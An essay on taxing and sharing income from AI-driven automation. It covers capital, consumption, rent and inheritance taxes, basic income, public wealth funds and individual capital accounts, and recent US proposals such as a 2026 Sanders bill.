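A government can share out the income from machines by taxing it or by giving citizens some of the machines. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Once wages no longer mattered, families that saved more or earned higher returns would grow richer relative to everyone else. A tax whose rate rises with wealth can offset this advantage. If large fortunes earn 7 per cent a year and small ones earn 4, a yearly tax of about 3 per cent on the large ones lets both grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect such a tax to be easier to justify than today's taxes on the rich, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work and many people think inherited income is less deserved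 than pay.

Capital can leave a country that taxes it, though, and full automation would probably help it leave faster. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, and they might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Fast growth would also let investors shift capital abroad quickly without moving any equipment. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she reinvests all her returns in the other. The other country will have twice as much of her capital after about eight years if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but after only about seven months if it earns 100 per cent.

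Large countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel point out that such threats work because the havens' economies are small. A haven that had attracted most of the world's robot factories might be too powerful to threaten.

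The nearest thing to a global capital tax so far is the 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies' profits, which more than 130 countries agreed in 2021. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not adopt it, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as production needs them. Savers want a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less or invest abroad, and machines become scarcer until each earns enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages.

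How much of a tax on capital income falls on workers depends on how strongly savers react to it and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60, and the government taxes capital income at 20 per cent. If savers react fully, the stock of machines shrinks until each machine earns 25 per cent more before tax, which restores the original after-tax return.

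| Savers' reaction | σ | Stock of machines | Wages | Tax revenue | Wages plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Unchanged | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Full | 0.5 | −18% | 50.9 | 8.2 | 59.2 |
| Full | 1 | −31% | 51.7 | 6.9 | 58.6 |
| Full | 2 | −50% | 52.9 | 5.0 | 57.9 |

If savers react fully, workers end up slightly worse off than before, even if the government gives them all the revenue. In the table, their wages fall slightly less when substitution is easier, although Albrecht says they fall further. A higher σ drives away more capital, but workers also depend on it less. The revenue does shrink as σ rises.

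A high capital share makes the tax far more harmful to workers than a high σ does. If workers start with only 30 per cent of income and σ is 2, the same tax cuts their wages from 30 to about 20, and adding the revenue raises their income only to 26. Albrecht's warning therefore becomes more serious as automation advances, if savers react fully.

With σ at 1, workers gain from the tax unless the stock of machines falls by more than 27 per cent. A full reaction reduces it by 31 per cent, so a slightly weaker one would leave them better off. Even with a full reaction, workers would gain at first, because the stock shrinks only as machines wear out. Albrecht treats a full reaction as a long-run benchmark and grants that its assumptions could fail. The benchmark is most realistic for a small country acting alone, whose investors can move their money abroad. A global tax would remove that option,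 though savers could still spend their money instead.

Albrecht mainly describes a transition in which capital might receive 50 to 70 per cent of income and workers still matter, while Trammell and Patel describe what comes after it. Once machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, so a capital tax slows growth but cannot lower wages. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year and savers need a 3 per cent return to make waiting worthwhile. In the standard model, the economy then grows by about 17 per cent a year. A 20 per cent tax on capital income cuts this to about 13 per cent, and after 20 years the economy is about half as large as it would have been. Even so, someone with no capital is better off with a share of the tax revenue than without one.

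### Taxes that leave saving alone

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats a consumption tax as the main replacement for taxes on pay. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic.) A consumption tax does not penalise saving. Suppose 100 dollars would grow to 200 in ten years. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, the money buys 80 dollars' worth of goods now or 160 later, so waiting still doubles what it buys. A 50 per cent tax on the interest would leave 150 dollars after ten years.

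A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on all existing wealth. At a rate of 50 per cent, it is equivalent to taking a third of both. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone, the policy redistributes money from people who spend a lot to people who spend little.

Taxes on pay become inadequate as the labour share falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that such a tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is

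labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

where ε here measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, a labour share of 60 per cent allows up to 46 per cent of output. Below a labour share of about 29 per cent, even the best possible rate raises less than the 25 per cent of output that all American taxes raise today. A consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent would raise that amount. Evasion and untaxed work at home limit how high the rate can go, and where those limits bind Korinek and Lockwood accept some taxation of ordinary returns to capital.

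Trammell agreed, in a note added to the essay in January 2026, that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal sums, would not make a fully automated economy less efficient. But ownership would keep getting more concentrated, and owners might delay spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.

A consumption tax would also raise little if the owners of AI reinvested almost everything. Korinek and Lockwood model this case with an AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live on the tax it pays. The best tax is about 4 per cent a year of the entity's capital, the rate at which people discount the future. If that capital earned 20 per cent a year, the tax would take about a quarter of the entity's income. Under another common assumption about how people trade present against future consumption, the best rate is 11 per cent, which would take nearly two thirds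 of that income. The calculation assumes that the entity spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate, so it leaves out the reaction that worries Albrecht.

Until then, they advise against taxing robots or computing power that firms use in production. They would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, as a value-added tax does.

Taxes on rents also don't discourage saving, because rents are by definition returns above what an investor needs. One method is to let firms deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. Suppose the tax rate is 21 per cent and a firm spends 100 on a project that returns 105 a year later. The deduction saves the firm 21, so it invests only 79 of its own money. It pays 22 in tax on the proceeds and keeps 83, which is the same 5 per cent return it would earn without the tax. If the project returns 150 instead, the state gives up 21 at the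 start and collects 31.5 a year later. The state in effect holds a 21 per cent non-voting share in the project. Rents are hard to tell apart from rewards for taking risks. If one AI laboratory succeeds and many fail, the successful one looks very profitable, but its profits may partly be a reward for the risk its investors took.

Land and minerals cannot move abroad to escape a tax, but they earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so even a tax that took all of it would be too small to limit inequality by itself. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend in their lifetimes, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing the living does.

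### Income without control

A basic income pays everyone the same amount in cash. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could fund one worth 11 per cent of GDP if AI were five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appear. That income would be very roughly 10,000 dollars a year for each American. If the state's share of AI profits rose from 15 to 33 per cent, the threshold would fall to three times. Strong competition between AI firms raises the threshold, because it passes the gains to customers as lower prices and leaves less profit to tax.

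A basic income does not change who owns capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. The table applies the same criterion to the taxes.

| Measure | What it does to incomes | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Shrinks the largest fortunes, at a cost to saving | More people, if the state hands on the proceeds as capital |
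| Consumption tax, paid back equally | Evens out spending | Existing owners |
| Basic income | Puts a floor under everyone | Existing owners, subject to law |
| Taxes on land, resources and rents | Raise money at little cost to growth | Existing owners |
| Inheritance tax | Narrows gaps between families over generations | Ownership is less likely to stay in one family |
| Public wealth fund | Pays for dividends or public services | The government, as a shareholder |
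| Individual capital accounts | Pay dividends to each citizen | Citizens, or the managers of their funds |

Trammell and Ho give three reasons for a state to hand out capital rather than pay a basic income and let people buy shares with it. Many people would save too little or invest badly. Widely held capital also protects everyone from a few powerful owners, a benefit that individual buyers don't take into account. And a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. As an extreme case, meant mainly as an illustration, Trammell and Ho suggest that citizens might hold switches that could shut down particular machines, which would work like a strike. Putting such switches in power stations would clearly be dangerous.

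Alaska shows how easily politicians can cut a payment. The state has invested part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend from about 2,050 dollars to about 1,020, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that it depended on what politicians decided each year. The fund itself survived because the state's constitution protects its principal. Norway spends the returns from its fund on public services, and the fund votes its shares in thousands of foreign companies. Parliament limits withdrawals to roughly 3 per cent of the fund a year, but only by convention.

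A fund can also raise less than people expect. If a government buys AI shares at the market price, it pays for the profits investors expect, so it gains only if AI does better. Korinek and Lockwood therefore value such holdings mainly as insurance that pays out in the same future where wage tax revenue collapses. To redistribute existing wealth, the government has to acquire the shares for less than they are worth.

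### What is on the table

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would require AI companies with more than 200 million dollars in annual sales to give half of their stock to a public fund, which he values at 7 trillion dollars. According to Fortune (2026), a 5 per cent dividend would pay every American about 1,000 dollars a year. Newsday (2026) reports that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

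For the plan's figures to work, the companies would have to pay out about 700 billion dollars a year, since the other shareholders would receive the same dividend. Leading developers were still losing money when they last disclosed results in detail, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. The bill also covers any company that later reaches 200 million dollars in sales. Founders would know in advance that they would lose half of their firm at that point, which would discourage investment much as a continuing tax does. The president would also gain influence over companies that the government regulates.

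Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans favour the proposal. Sanders says in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "not enthusiastic" about it.

OpenAI published its own plan in April. The company suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and sustained returns from AI (Fortune, 2026), along with a public wealth fund and safety nets that expand automatically (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). Altman called the plan a starting point. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026).

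Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may welcome a government shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly, and has a reason to rescue the company if it fails.

Much less has become law. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), an October critique of the wealth fund idea, still treats the American schemes as proposals. The federal government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 in return for grants, but pays citizens no dividend from it. The closest thing to individual capital accounts is a provision of the 2025 tax law, which puts 1,000 dollars into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track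 American shares, and the fund managers would vote those shares. At a return of 7 per cent a year, the 1,000 dollars would grow to about 3,400 dollars by the time the child turned 18.

The same law raised the amount that each person can leave free of federal estate tax to $15 million. It also lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. This deduction would suit a tax on rents, but firms can also deduct the interest on their loans, so a data centre built with borrowed money can receive a subsidy.

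### Steering AI towards work that needs people

Acemoglu would rather influence which technologies firms develop than share out the income afterwards. He argues that markets automate too much, partly because the tax system rewards it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that American taxes took more than 25 per cent of the return to labour but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4 per cent and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The rise in employment is considerable, but the rise in the labour share is small compared with its fall since 2000. Acemoglu also wants public research money to fund tools that give people new tasks, such as software that helps an electrician diagnose unfamiliar faults.

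Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion for a world in which redistribution is costly. Ordinary tax theory rejects a tax on robots, but they find that it can be worthwhile in such a world because it leads inventors to work on technology that raises wages. Korinek and Lockwood report that, in Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, steering innovation this way stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

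Trammell and Patel think that a programme to keep labour scarce for ever is hopeless, because growing wages eventually make it worth buying any machine that can replace a worker, even if the machine is taxed. A tax that doubles the cost of the machine delays the switch to machines by 35 years if wages grow by 2 per cent a year, but by only about seven years if they grow by 10 per cent. Steering therefore delays the switch longest when AI progress is slow. A country that steers alone may also lose business to countries that do not.

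In the model in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), greater concentration of wealth leads a democracy to automate too little and a government of the rich to automate too much. Tax policy that steers automation could therefore reverse direction if the owners of capital gained control of the government.

### What has to come early

If people lose political leverage as machines replace them, a majority that can tax capital today may be unable to do so when it most needs to. Trammell and Ho warn that fewer ways of sharing control could be politically feasible even as technology makes new ones possible. Weinzierl (2025) observes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that earlier changes in taxation responded to economic upheaval, and that some came late. People could wait then without losing their leverage, because employers and armies still needed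 them.

Acting early conflicts with Albrecht's point that capital taxes harm workers most while production still depends on their labour. Some measures avoid this conflict. Taxes on rents and consumption do not reduce the stock of machines, and a government can build up a wealth fund or individual accounts while wages are still high enough to help pay for them. A law could also set a capital tax that starts only if the labour share falls below, say, 35 per cent, similar to OpenAI's automatic safety nets. Savers who expected the tax might invest less beforehand, but workers would avoid most of the harm while they still earned most of the income.

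An early law is useful only if it is hard to undo. A later government can cancel a basic income by leaving it out of one budget, but to cancel individual accounts it would have to confiscate property from millions of people. Courts that protect large owners would then have to explain why they did not protect small ones. This legal protection would be weaker if one office controlled an automated police force.
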